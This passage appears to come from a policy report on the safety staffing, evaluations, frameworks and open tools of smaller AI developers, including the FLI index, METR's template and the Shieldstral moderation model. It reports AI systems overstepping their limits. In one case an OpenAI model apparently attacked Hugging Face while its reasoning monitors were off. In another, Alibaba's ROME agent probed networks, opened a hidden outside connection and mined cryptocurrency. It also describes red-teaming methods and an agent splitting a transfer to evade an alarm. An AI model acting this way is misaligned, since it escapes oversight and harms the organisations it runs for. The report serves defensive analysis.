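Evaluating a model doesn't take less work at a smaller company either. Under The Future Society's assumptions, evaluating one mid-sized model takes about 16.5 person-months of the developer's own time. Two people have 24 person-months a year before holidays, so one release would take more than two-thirds of their time, and they would need help to evaluate a second in the same year.

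A simple model with a fixed part and a proportional part, like the one for compliance costs, shows how far a fixed ratio can go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that every company needs three safety staff plus one for every hundred employees:

| Employees | Staff at 3.4% | Staff in the model | Share in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 3.6 | 6% |
| 300 | 10 | 6 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 34 | 13 | 1.3% |

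With these values, the 3.4% rule gives companies with fewer than about 125 employees too few safety staff and larger companies too many. That threshold moves if either value changes, and a developer needs a task-by-task calculation to find its own values. A company of 60 would have two safety staff under the rule, but it might need less than one full-time person if its model is weak, or eight if its model is strong at cyberattacks.

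Even a ratio adjusted for size would describe only what companies do, and common practice can be inadequate. If all four frontier companies halved their safety teams, the average would drop to 1.7%, and a follower with 2% would be above average although no model had become safer. These companies compete with one another and have reasons to spend money elsewhere. The highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index was a C+.

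OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face's servers in July is a more concrete warning. OpenAI has the largest publicly reported safety staff, and its ratio is above Olson's average. Yet it took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and realised this only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. The tools that monitor the models' written reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required".

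More staff might not have prevented this, since people noticed a problem and misjudged it. But the case does show that 200 people and a ratio above 4% don't guarantee basic monitoring. That doesn't mean every developer needs a higher ratio than OpenAI's. A small laboratory whose agents couldn't break out of a test environment faces less of this risk and might need only a modest team to handle it.

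Ratios are still useful for spotting extremes. If a developer has 1,000 employees, a model near the frontier and two safety staff, it should have to explain who does its safety work. Headcounts would be easier to interpret if companies reported them the same way every year. The Future of Life Institute's question is a good start because it has companies count each person once, by main team, and separate product safety from longer-term research. A fuller version would add separate lines for security, legal work, contractors and the person-months other teams contributed to the last release.

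## Which safety work gets done and which is left out

A company with ten safety staff would report the same headcount whether they worked on content filters or on tests for biological risk. The fullest public comparison of companies' safety work is the July 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its evidence suggests that companies trailing the leaders mostly do the safety work that users and regulators can see in the product. They rarely report testing for dangerous capabilities, and most publish little or no safety research.

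### How the index works

The index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

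| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

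Anthropic scored highest of the nine. The gaps between Anthropic and the other five companies in the table matter more than the order of those five, and the 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is meaningless.

The reviewers applied the same standards to companies of every size, which is harsh on non-frontier developers in places. In the existential safety domain, for example, they looked for a plan to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, which is less urgent for a company whose models are well behind the leaders. But leaving that domain out would change the scores little, raising Anthropic's to about 2.9 and Mistral's to at most 0.4.

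A few indicators have little to do with safety work inside a company, such as whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Axios points out that several of the reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. The index's appendix, which gives the evidence for each indicator by company, is therefore more useful here than the grades.

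### What each company did

The table below summarises those entries. The first column shows how often each company's model refused harmful requests on AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. This refusal rate is a rough measure of product safeguards. "None found" means the institute found no public evidence.

| Company | Refusals on AIR-Bench | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Trials with people | Outside testing before release | Published framework | Safety research publications, 2023 to May 2026 |
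|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 86% | Biology, chemistry, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Only for an earlier model | Yes | Yes | 46 |
| xAI | 77% | Biology, chemistry, cyber, deception | None found | None found | Yes | 0 |
| Z.ai | 94% | None found | None found | None, by its own account | No | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 86% | None found | None found | None found | No | 4 |
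| DeepSeek | 78% | None found | None found | None found | No | 0 |
| Mistral | 40% | None found | None found | None found | No | 0 |

All five followers have some product safeguards, some of them strong. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 refused more of the AIR-Bench requests than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did, but Mistral Large 3 refused far fewer than any other model.

Mistral also came last on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford, with an average of 0.67 out of 1, but that result is less reliable. Much of the gap comes from one test, of social bias, on which Mistral's model scored 0.14. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on the same test, probably because of how it formatted its answers, and its published average can be reproduced only by leaving that score out. Without the bias test, Mistral's average is about 0.8, slightly above Z.ai's.

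A model that refuses ordinary harmful requests may still answer the most dangerous ones. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tests models on expert-level virology questions that specialists think a model should refuse. On its dashboard, where lower is better, Z.ai's model scored 98.4%, Alibaba's 99.5%, and DeepSeek's and Mistral's 100%, so these models apparently answered nearly every question. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% and xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 43.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model, did no better than Alibaba's, so the problem isn't limited to smaller developers.

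Z.ai has done part of the work for a cyber evaluation. Its technical report gives GLM-5 a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of finding vulnerabilities in real software. The institute did not count this as a risk assessment, because Z.ai presented the score as a measure of ability and drew no conclusion about misuse. To turn it into a safety test, someone would have to compare the score with other available models' scores, try harder to elicit the model's full ability, and decide what score would require action. That would probably take one person a few weeks.

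Even the richest companies left out some safety work. None of the nine reported a controlled trial of whether its current flagship model helps people do harm, although Anthropic had run two for its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. None had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations either. A small developer that omits both has the same two gaps as Anthropic and OpenAI.

The research column counts only work relevant to extreme risks, such as interpretability or tests for deception, and leaves out papers on hallucination. Companies can also help outside researchers without publishing research of their own. Mistral, Z.ai and DeepSeek release the weights of their best models, and DeepSeek also releases checkpoints from partway through training.

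The table leaves out security because companies say too little about how they protect their models for the institute to compare them. But the incidents the institute lists show some of what goes wrong. In 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password. It held over a million records, including users' chats. DeepSeek had no security contact, so the researchers emailed many addresses and guessed at LinkedIn profiles. Someone locked the database within about half an hour. The fix was easy, but apparently nobody had been checking for this kind of mistake.

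An incident at Alibaba shows that ordinary security work can catch problems with a model's behaviour. During training, an experimental agent called ROME began, without being told to, to probe internal networks, open a hidden connection to an outside server and use some of the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The first alert came from Alibaba's firewall, not the research team. A start-up that trains agents without anyone monitoring its network traffic might not notice such activity until it received its computing bill.

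### How much of the gap is secrecy?

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, so their low grades partly reflect how little they disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Z.ai did respond and described some unpublished work, saying that it keeps logs of all internal use of its models for at least 30 days and analyses them for abnormal activity. The four companies that didn't respond may well do similar work.

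But secrecy probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Z.ai answered the survey and scored almost the same as Alibaba, which didn't answer it. In some of its answers, Z.ai confirmed that it was not doing certain work, such as outside testing before release. Outsiders can also run benchmarks on a model even if its developer discloses nothing.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers. It argued that businesses using its models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them, and can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair defence of a model that refuses less, since a bank may prefer its own filters to Mistral's. But Z.ai and DeepSeek also release their best models' weights, and their models refused about twice as many AIR-Bench requests as Mistral's. The argument also doesn't cover dangerous-capability evaluation. Few banks could test whether a model helps people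 make biological weapons, and if each customer had to do it, they would repeat work that Mistral could do once.

The index is also six months old. Mistral has since worked with outside security companies to test Large 4, so a new edition should record at least some outside testing for cyber risk.

### Frameworks from smaller developers

Twenty companies promised to write safety frameworks under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Only the twelve in METR's comparison had published one by December 2025. Mistral signed the commitments but had not published a framework by 3 June 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which signed a similar set of Chinese commitments, had not published one by then either. The Chinese commitments ask companies to name a leader responsible for AI safety and set up specialised teams, but one of the index's reviewers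 dismissed them as generic.

If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, Mistral should have a framework by now, but the Code of Practice doesn't require it to publish the full text.

Four of the twelve developers are less prominent, and their frameworks differ a lot. METR checked each framework for nine common elements, including thresholds (levels of capability that require new safeguards) and conditions for stopping work.

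| Developer | Main risks covered | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting | Elements present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Biological threats, cyberattacks | Yes | Deployment and development | 9 of 9 |
| Magic | Cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves, biological weapons | Yes | Development | 7 of 9 |
| Naver | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons | No | Deployment | 5 of 9 |
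| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code | No | Neither | 4 of 9 |

On this count, G42 matches Anthropic and OpenAI, and both G42 and Magic do better than xAI, which has six of the nine elements.

Cohere's list of risks suits a company that sells to businesses, whose customers are much more likely to encounter insecure code than a biological weapon. Concentrating on risks like insecure code may even be the right choice for a model that is clearly weaker than others already available. But the framework sets no capability threshold at which Cohere's staff would start testing for more severe risks. Cohere could fix this by adding one sentence that commits it to a full evaluation once a model passes a given score on a public benchmark.

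Thresholds can also be expensive to apply. A model crosses G42's biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. It crosses Magic's if it lets a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert make a new biological threat. The most direct evidence for either would come from trials with people. If a model does well on cheaper written tests, a small team has to pay for such a trial or assume that the model has crossed the threshold and add the safeguards. Making that assumption requires fewer evaluators, but the safeguards could delay a launch or make the product worse.

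METR found provisions on accountability in all twelve frameworks, but some are thin. xAI's framework passes METR's check, yet the index's reviewers found that it does not name anyone with authority over deployment decisions or set up a body to advise on, audit or oversee them. The framework also allows xAI to release a model when it expects the benefits to outweigh the risk a benchmark has identified. At Meta, by contrast, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model or ask for more testing. A small company can copy this at no cost, because it only has to write down who decides. If that person is also in charge of the launch, the company should name someone else who can object.

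Staffing is not among METR's nine elements, and promises of resources tend to be vague. Anthropic's framework makes one executive responsible for allocating "sufficient" resources to safety. Meta promises sufficient people, money and computing power. The Seoul commitments also include providing sufficient resources. An outsider could not tell from any of this wording whether two people are enough. A more useful framework would list the tests required before each release and the person-months the company has set aside for them.

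### Does money explain the gaps?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies with the highest scores, are among the world's richest AI developers. Their money surely helps, because it pays for biologists, long test runs and researchers who don't work on the next product. It would be unreasonable to expect a start-up to publish 46 pieces of safety research.

But a shortage of money would mainly lead companies to cut expensive work, and much of what is missing is cheap. Suppose that writing a framework takes two person-months and a whistleblowing policy half a month, and that running public biology and cyber tests on a version of the model without refusal training takes another month and a half. At €10,000 per person-month, the total is

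(2 + 0.5 + 1.5) × €10,000 = €40,000

which is about a hundredth of one percent of the annual revenue run rate that Mistral passed in 2025. It is also less than 1% of the payroll of a forty-person start-up. These times are guesses, and they cover only a first version of each task. Even if the true cost were five times as high, Mistral could easily afford it.

A company can have money and still lack people. The engineer who could run the tests may be preparing the launch, and experienced evaluators are hard to hire. A staff shortage explains omitted safety work better for a team of forty than for companies the size of Mistral or Z.ai.

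xAI is the clearest evidence that money isn't enough. In July 2025 it won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, about €1.4 million, is less than 1% of that. Yet xAI got an F overall, and its worst failure was in basic product safeguards. Its image generator produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on X during one 24-hour period in January 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Future of Life Institute. Other researchers estimated that it made around 3 million such images in less than two weeks, about 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI first blamed users. It later restricted the editing of pictures of real people on X, but investigators found that the separate Grok app still allowed it.

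xAI did not neglect everything, however. Grok refused hazardous virology questions about as often as Claude did. Biological and chemical weapons are also the only risks for which xAI's framework sets out, step by step, how someone might cause harm and where the model should withhold help. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that xAI built good safeguards where someone had worked out in detail what they had to prevent.

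Alibaba is a second counterexample. It is one of China's largest companies and has far more money than Z.ai, but their scores are nearly identical. Alibaba has published four pieces of safety research, while Z.ai has published none, and Alibaba's model did better on HELM Safety. Otherwise, both companies lack the same things.

Some small developers do more than their size would predict. The start-up Magic has a policy that covers four severe risks, including two that G42's leaves out, and commits it to developing detailed dangerous-capability evaluations before it deploys frontier coding models. Magic has only promised these evaluations, and publishing a policy is much easier than doing the tests. Apertus is a better example because its small team finished and published its safety work, from filtering the training data to the experiment with planted behaviour. Apertus is a public project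 with no sales targets, which probably made this easier, but it shows that a small team can do a fair amount of safety work when it plans for it from the start.

### Rules, customers and leaders

National rules best explain the pattern at the Chinese companies. China's binding rules require developers to register their algorithms, assess security before launch, keep records of training data, label AI-generated content and make models refuse certain requests. Penalties include suspension of the service and fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Fifty million yuan would be about 7% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. When the institute collected its evidence, no binding national rule explicitly covered the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control.

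The results fit these incentives fairly well. All three Chinese companies in the index have to label AI-generated text, while Google DeepMind is the only one of the other six found to mark it. Z.ai's model refused 94% of the AIR-Bench requests and almost none of the virology questions. It may refuse too many innocent questions, since it scored only 0.46 on XSTest, which checks whether a model is both helpful and harmless. DeepSeek fits less well, because its model refused only 78% of the AIR-Bench requests even though the company is subject to the same rules.

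The Future of Life Institute warned its reviewers that Chinese and American companies are hard to compare fairly. American companies often make voluntary commitments, while Chinese ones tend to follow official standards, sometimes before they are final. The shortage of public commitments from Chinese companies may therefore partly reflect how they deal with their government. The index still recommends that Z.ai and Alibaba do their own safety research, and describes complete deference to government guidance as passivity. A draft standard from Shanghai lists malware, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the capabilities to evaluate. If China adopts a similar national standard, Chinese developers will probably start running these tests, because they already have staff who handle the existing ones.

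Mistral had the lowest score even though it is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest rules. This seems to be only weak evidence against the importance of rules, because the AI Office could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The next edition of the index will be a better test.

Customers also influence which work gets done. Mistral trains on consumers' conversations by default, but not on those of customers who pay for its enterprise chatbot or its programming interface. xAI pays outsiders up to $20,000 for reporting a serious security flaw, but its reward programme excludes faults in how its models behave. Both companies protect what business customers are likely to ask about. Defence work, which brings in 10% to 15% of Mistral's revenue, may have a similar effect, because armed forces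 want control over how they use a model. Outsiders can't easily tell whether customers don't want more safety testing or have never been offered it.

Leaders' beliefs probably also matter. The reviewers described Mistral as the most dismissive of severe risks among the nine companies, which is consistent with Mensch's public comments. Meta provides better evidence, because its leadership changed while its wealth stayed roughly the same. The reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after the reshuffle. It added loss of control to its framework, brought in several outside testers for its Muse Spark model, and rose from sixth place to fourth. New laws were approaching at the same time, so the reshuffle may not fully explain these changes. Meta also weakened its framework by replacing a promise to stop developing a model at the highest level of risk with a promise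 to add safeguards.

Leaders' public statements are a poor guide to what their companies do. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety, yet xAI scored below Z.ai and Alibaba. Asking who can delay a release, and whether that person has ever done so, is a more useful way to judge a developer.

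## Using open evaluations and safety tools

Smaller developers can start much of the safety work they leave out with free policy templates, test software and moderation models. These resources cover part of most tasks, and an engineer can install much of the software in a day. They save the most time on work that is the same for every developer. Staff still have to adapt each tool to their own model, check that it works and decide what to do about the results.

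| Tool | What a team can borrow | What its own staff still do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy template | Process text, definitions of risks, reporting deadlines | Set risk tiers, name the people responsible, forecast capabilities |
| Evaluation software | Code for running and scoring tests, and the tests themselves | Choose tests, elicit the model's full ability, interpret scores |
| Automated red-teaming | Attack methods and prompts | Check the successes, repair the model, test again |
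| Moderation model | A trained classifier | Write the rules, set the threshold, check it on their own traffic |
| Monitoring tools | Lists of known illegal images, review software | Investigate alerts and act on them |

### A template for the safety framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is in the public domain, so any developer can copy it. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of a hypothetical frontier developer, drawing mainly on the Code of Practice. The current version, from 13 August 2025, follows the final Code, though METR warns that it may not fully comply.

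The template supplies most of the process text. It defines the four main risks, orders the steps of a risk assessment, sets standards for evaluations, and includes the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents. It also lists what evaluators need from the developer, such as a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A small company would otherwise have to work all this out from the Code.

The developer can quickly fill in some of the template's blanks, such as the names of the people with each responsibility. Others take more work, because the developer has to write its own risk tier for harmful manipulation, choose a security goal, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier of each risk. The template suggests points for running lighter tests, such as each doubling of effective compute, but the developer has to justify the ones it chooses.

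METR includes example tiers for the other main risks. A model reaches the cyber tier if it can succeed half the time at attack exercises that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Staff need exercises with known human completion times to apply this threshold. METR also says its example safeguards may not be sufficient for their tiers.

Copying the text unread is risky because it contains demanding promises. Before offering a model in the chemical and biological tier to outsiders, the developer must verify that "thousands of hours" of red-teaming cannot find a universal jailbreak. Even 2,000 hours is about 1.2 FTE for a year. The developer also promises not to publish such a model's weights.

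Followers may reach this tier sooner than they expect. METR presumes a model is in this tier if it does about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless better evidence suggests otherwise. Those were leading models in mid-2025, so a developer eighteen months behind the frontier would be at roughly that level now. If it publishes weights, it would need stronger evidence that its model is below the tier, or a different tier it can defend. It should find this out before it adopts the policy.

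The template might halve the two person-months assumed earlier for writing a framework, though this is a guess. It would save time on drafting, but deciding on the tiers would take as long as before.

### Software and tests for evaluations

Inspect is an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute for testing language models. A test combines a set of tasks, a method for presenting them to the model and a method for scoring the answers. Inspect provides components for each part, including tools for agents, multi-turn conversations and grading by another model, so a team doesn't have to write this code for every benchmark.

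The framework comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. *Inspect Evals*, a library that the UK AI Security Institute created with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, includes tests of whether attackers can make an agent leak data and whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also released a free engineering playbook and, also for free, parts of the software behind its own evaluations.

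The library changes quickly. Its latest release, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), is dated 23 November and is still in beta. A developer should record which version it used so that it doesn't mistake a change in the test for a change in the model. The framework's MIT licence permits commercial use (UK AI Security Institute, *inspect-ai 0.3.224*, 2026), but a test's questions can have a different licence from the software. Both packages list English as their language, though individual tests may use others.

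Running costs depend on the test. A set of multiple-choice questions costs little, while agents working on long tasks can use a lot of computing time. METR's template tells evaluators to keep an agent running until its performance levels off or the computing costs as much as a skilled person would. At €120,000 a year and 1,700 hours, a person costs about €71 an hour, so 40 eight-hour tasks with five attempts at each could cost up to

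40 × 5 × 8 × €71 ≈ €114,000

Most runs would stop well short of that, but a small team should set a budget first.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers ordinary content safety, including violent crime, hate, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) describes an early MLCommons benchmark as a proof of concept that used Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, to judge answers. The judge's mistakes affect the scores, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same benchmark version and the same judge. Like the refusal benchmarks, AILuminate does not replace tests of dangerous capabilities.

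METR suggests Cybench and CVE-Bench for cybersecurity, and WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test for biology. Its list for manipulation has only two entries, both about persuasion, so a team will find fewer evaluations to reuse there.

### Automated red-teaming

In automated red-teaming, one model typically writes an attack, the developer's model answers, and a third model judges whether the attack worked. The first model then revises its prompt and tries again. François and colleagues list several tools for this, including PyRIT and GOAT. PyRIT is an open framework for finding security and safety faults. GOAT imitates conversations with a hostile user and combines several attack techniques.

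These tools replace much of the manual prompting and can run overnight. Someone still has to read a sample of the attacks marked as successful, because the automated judge makes mistakes, then decide which ones matter, fix the model and run the attacks again. Someone also has to add the subjects and languages the tools don't cover.

Agents are harder to test because harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. François and colleagues give the example of a banking agent that avoids the alarm on a $30,000 transfer by scheduling three transfers of $9,999 at 3 a.m. They also warn that developers may prefer simple red-teaming because its findings are easier to fix. Small teams with a launch date to meet are presumably the most tempted to do this.

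### How Shieldstral applies written rules

A moderation model checks users' messages to the main model, the main model's answers, or both. Older ones sort text into fixed categories. Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026, takes its rules in ordinary language, so a developer can change a rule without retraining.

Each request has three parts: an instruction about context and strictness, a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image to check. The model's answer is a single word. The software takes the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", *y* and *n*, and converts them to a number between 0 and 1:

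score = e^*y* ÷ (e^*y* + e^*n*)

By default, Mistral's Shieldstral 1.0 3B flags content that scores above 0.5. Its model card recommends asking about one rule at a time, so checking ten rules separately takes ten calls. A developer can instead list the categories in the instruction and ask one broad question about whether the content is unsafe.

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained Shieldstral on about 54 million examples. Many of these pair the same text with two similar questions, only one of which fits. For instance, a message about setting fire to a house might appear once with a question about physical violence and once with a question about another kind of harm. This teaches the model to apply the rule it has been given instead of flagging anything unpleasant.

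Accuracy is usually reported as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the model flags). Shieldstral averaged 84.9% on text, matching OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a model nearly seven times its size. On unfamiliar rules, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and OpenAI's model scored 94.1%, but OpenAI's model is slower because it reasons before answering. The table also includes Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, another model that accepts custom rules.

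| F1 score, % | Shieldstral (3B) | GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | Nemotron 3.5 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, real prompts to a chatbot | 84.1 | 79.8 | 72.2 |
| English prompts | 91.4 | 87.7 | 88.7 |
| French prompts | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| Arabic prompts | 77.9 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| Indonesian prompts | 55.5 | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Indonesian answers | 94.1 | 95.0 | 96.6 |

Shieldstral is cheap to run. It has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and fits on one graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. Assuming such a processor rents for €0.50 an hour, running it continuously for a year costs about €4,400, which is less than half the cost of a person-month. But Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says the company doesn't offer it as a hosted service, so the developer's own engineers have to keep it running.

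### What happened on real posts

Shieldstral did much worse in an outside test. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and gave several models Bluesky's rules. Of 1,000 posts picked at random, 2.7% broke the rules, but Shieldstral flagged 34% of the 1,000. It caught nearly all the posts that broke the rules, but only about 7% of the posts it flagged did so, which gives an F1 score of 0.13. A general-purpose Mistral model with no special safety training flagged 9.7% and had an F1 score of 0.35.

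The two sets of results differ partly because they come from different kinds of data. Benchmarks usually contain a large share of harmful examples, while real traffic contains few, so even a modest false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real cases. Social media posts also differ from conversations with a chatbot, and Shieldstral did well on ToxicChat, which contains such conversations. A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold above 0.5, but the classifier will then miss more harmful content.

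False alarms matter for staffing if people review them. Suppose a service has 2,000 conversations a day and a reviewer needs one minute for each flag. At the rates on random Bluesky posts, a year of reviewing takes:

- Shieldstral: 2,000 × 34.2% × 365 ÷ 60 ≈ 4,160 hours, or 2.4 FTE
- the general Mistral model: 2,000 × 9.7% × 365 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,180 hours, or 0.7 FTE

The choice of a free filter could therefore change the number of reviewers a company needs by more than one and a half. A company could avoid reviewing flagged messages by blocking them all automatically, but then a third of its users' messages might go unanswered.

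Larger general models scored even higher. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scored 0.52 and handled about 49 posts with images a minute, or 70,000 a day. Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 and cost $26 to $49 to run on all 4,000 posts, depending on how much of the policy the researchers included. At the higher price, checking 2,000 conversations a day would cost about $9,000 a year. A small team should try a general model as a filter before assuming that a specialised one is better.

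Majumdar and colleagues also found that adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. Bluesky's policy runs to about 3,000 words and Meta's to 26,000. Someone at the developer has to write equivalent rules for its own users and decide, for example, whether a mental health service should let people describe self-harm when asking for help.

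### Monitoring tools

Developers have much less to borrow for monitoring. François and colleagues found few tools for checking a model's safety once it is in use. Hash matching, which compares images with a database of known child abuse material, is well established, but it can't recognise new or AI-generated images, and some databases require permission to use. ROOST, a project that grew out of the same work, is building free tools for hash matching, reviewing flagged material and reporting it to the authorities.

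METR's template lists other sources that a developer can watch, including user complaints, public forums, code repositories and known malware. A developer that publishes weights depends on these because it can't see most conversations with its model. Software can collect the reports, but a person has to decide whether the model contributed to the harm and whether the deadline for an incident report has started. For a team with two safety staff, open evaluations and safety tools reduce this work less than any of their other work.

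### The Columbia Convening on standards and costs

The proceedings by François and colleagues come from the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists attended, and the organisers updated the report in April 2025. They favoured open models and tools, which makes their complaints about those tools more credible.

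Their main complaint about the effort involved was the lack of standards. Different groups had built overlapping tools that often didn't work together, so developers spent time connecting them. Datasets used different categories of harm, so anyone combining two had to relabel the examples. Developers working with open models did more of this work, because companies that sell access to closed models usually build in some filters.

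Work on a filter also continues after installation. The filter adds delay and uses memory, and the developer may have to retrain both it and the main model when users' behaviour changes. There was no standard way to compare filters across languages or types of content, so developers had to run their own comparisons. Participants asked for a practical "cookbook" for choosing the right tool for each problem.

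Filters that accept written rules now give developers the greater control that participants at the convening requested, and Inspect gives many tests a common format. But Shieldstral's developers had to design a separate conversion process for each dataset, which confirms the earlier complaint. They did that work once for everyone who uses the model, while each developer still has to connect the tools to its own product.

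### How borrowed tests fail

A well-made test can still give the wrong answer about a particular model. The most common reason is probably weak elicitation. Ministral-3B, the small model on which Shieldstral is built, caught none of the violations in a test of detailed rules. After training on public safety data, it scored 61.1%. The training added new skills as well as bringing out existing ones, but anyone who downloads a model can train it the same way. A team that ran the test once and recorded a zero would have badly underestimated what a user could train the model to do.

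METR recommends fine-tuning the model and trying different tools and prompts. Its template includes a question about whether the developer spent at least one FTE-week on elicitation for complex agent tasks, and allows lighter methods for models substantially behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* includes a protocol for elicitation experiments, but developers still need people to run them.

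Leaked questions can cause the opposite error, a score that is too high, because the model may reproduce answers memorized from its training data. Many test files contain a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to find the file and remove it from the training data. Outside testers usually can't do this check because they don't have the training data.

Training data can inflate a test score even if it contains no exact copies of the test questions. Adding artificial examples to Shieldstral's training raised its score from 61.1% to 84.4% on a validation set written by the same language models that wrote the examples. Calvi and colleagues guarded against this by having different models write the final test, with different categories. The finished version of Shieldstral scored 88.7% on the validation set and 91.3% on the final test, which suggests that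 it had learned more than the writing style of the models behind its training examples. A small team can use the same method by writing a few dozen new questions and checking whether the score drops.

Regional languages are a more predictable gap. Shieldstral's model card lists twelve languages, none of them from India or Southeast Asia, and the model scores 36 points lower on Indonesian prompts than on English ones. It does much better on Indonesian answers, so a developer in Indonesia could rely mainly on checking answers. Major languages have problems too. François and colleagues cite research that Perspective API, a Google filter, blocked more content in German than in other languages. *BabelSafe* (2026) offers a multilingual safety benchmark and a filter, BabelGuard, whose larger version accepts written rules. A team should still have native speakers check a sample, because a translated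 test may miss local slang and threats.

Some tests have become too easy to distinguish good models from mediocre ones. Shieldstral, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 look almost equally good on harmful prompts from HarmBench, scoring 99.4%, 99.3% and 97.9%, but Llama Guard 4 scores only 51.0% on ToxicChat. Cybench, a capability test, is also becoming too easy, since Mistral Large 4 has solved 93% of it. Easy tests are still good for screening, because a model that fails one is probably weak, but a developer whose model scores high needs a harder test.

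Finally, a team may get an accurate score and not know what it means. METR warns that benchmark scores don't map clearly to real-world harm. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly. Whether the model would help someone make a weapon depends on which questions it got right and which steps of the work are hardest in practice. METR's template gives specific criteria for the specialist knowledge the Code calls for: relevant research, experience in designing evaluations or at least three years of applied work in the field. Many small developers employ nobody who meets these criteria.

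Some doubt remains even with expert reviewers. Majumdar and colleagues agreed well on whether posts were harmful, but when two of them judged cases in which two models disagreed, they often differed about which model had made the better decision.

### What developers can share

Developers can share safety work that would be the same for someone else's model, such as software, test questions and attack methods. They generally can't share results in this way, though families of models are a partial exception. For example, Apertus publishes its training data, so one group could search that data for leaked test questions, and the developers of the more than a hundred models derived from Apertus would each need to search only the data they added. Elicitation methods that work on the original model are also likely to work on many of the derivatives, although each developer should check.

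Safety tests in a particular language are also worth sharing. One careful set of Indonesian test prompts could serve every developer in the region, and no single start-up has much reason to pay for it alone. Two banks could likewise start from the same moderation rules, but they would need different thresholds if one used its chatbot for customer complaints and the other for internal research.

Only the developer can test a filter on its own service's traffic, and the test takes more examples than one might expect. If 2.7% of conversations are harmful, as on Bluesky, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 27 harmful ones. A filter that caught 24 of them would have a measured recall of 89%, but with so few cases the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 98%. If two people each label all 1,000 conversations at one minute per conversation, they need about 33 hours in total, and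 they have to repeat the work for every language in which the service has many users.

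## Getting help from industry bodies, outside testers and regulators

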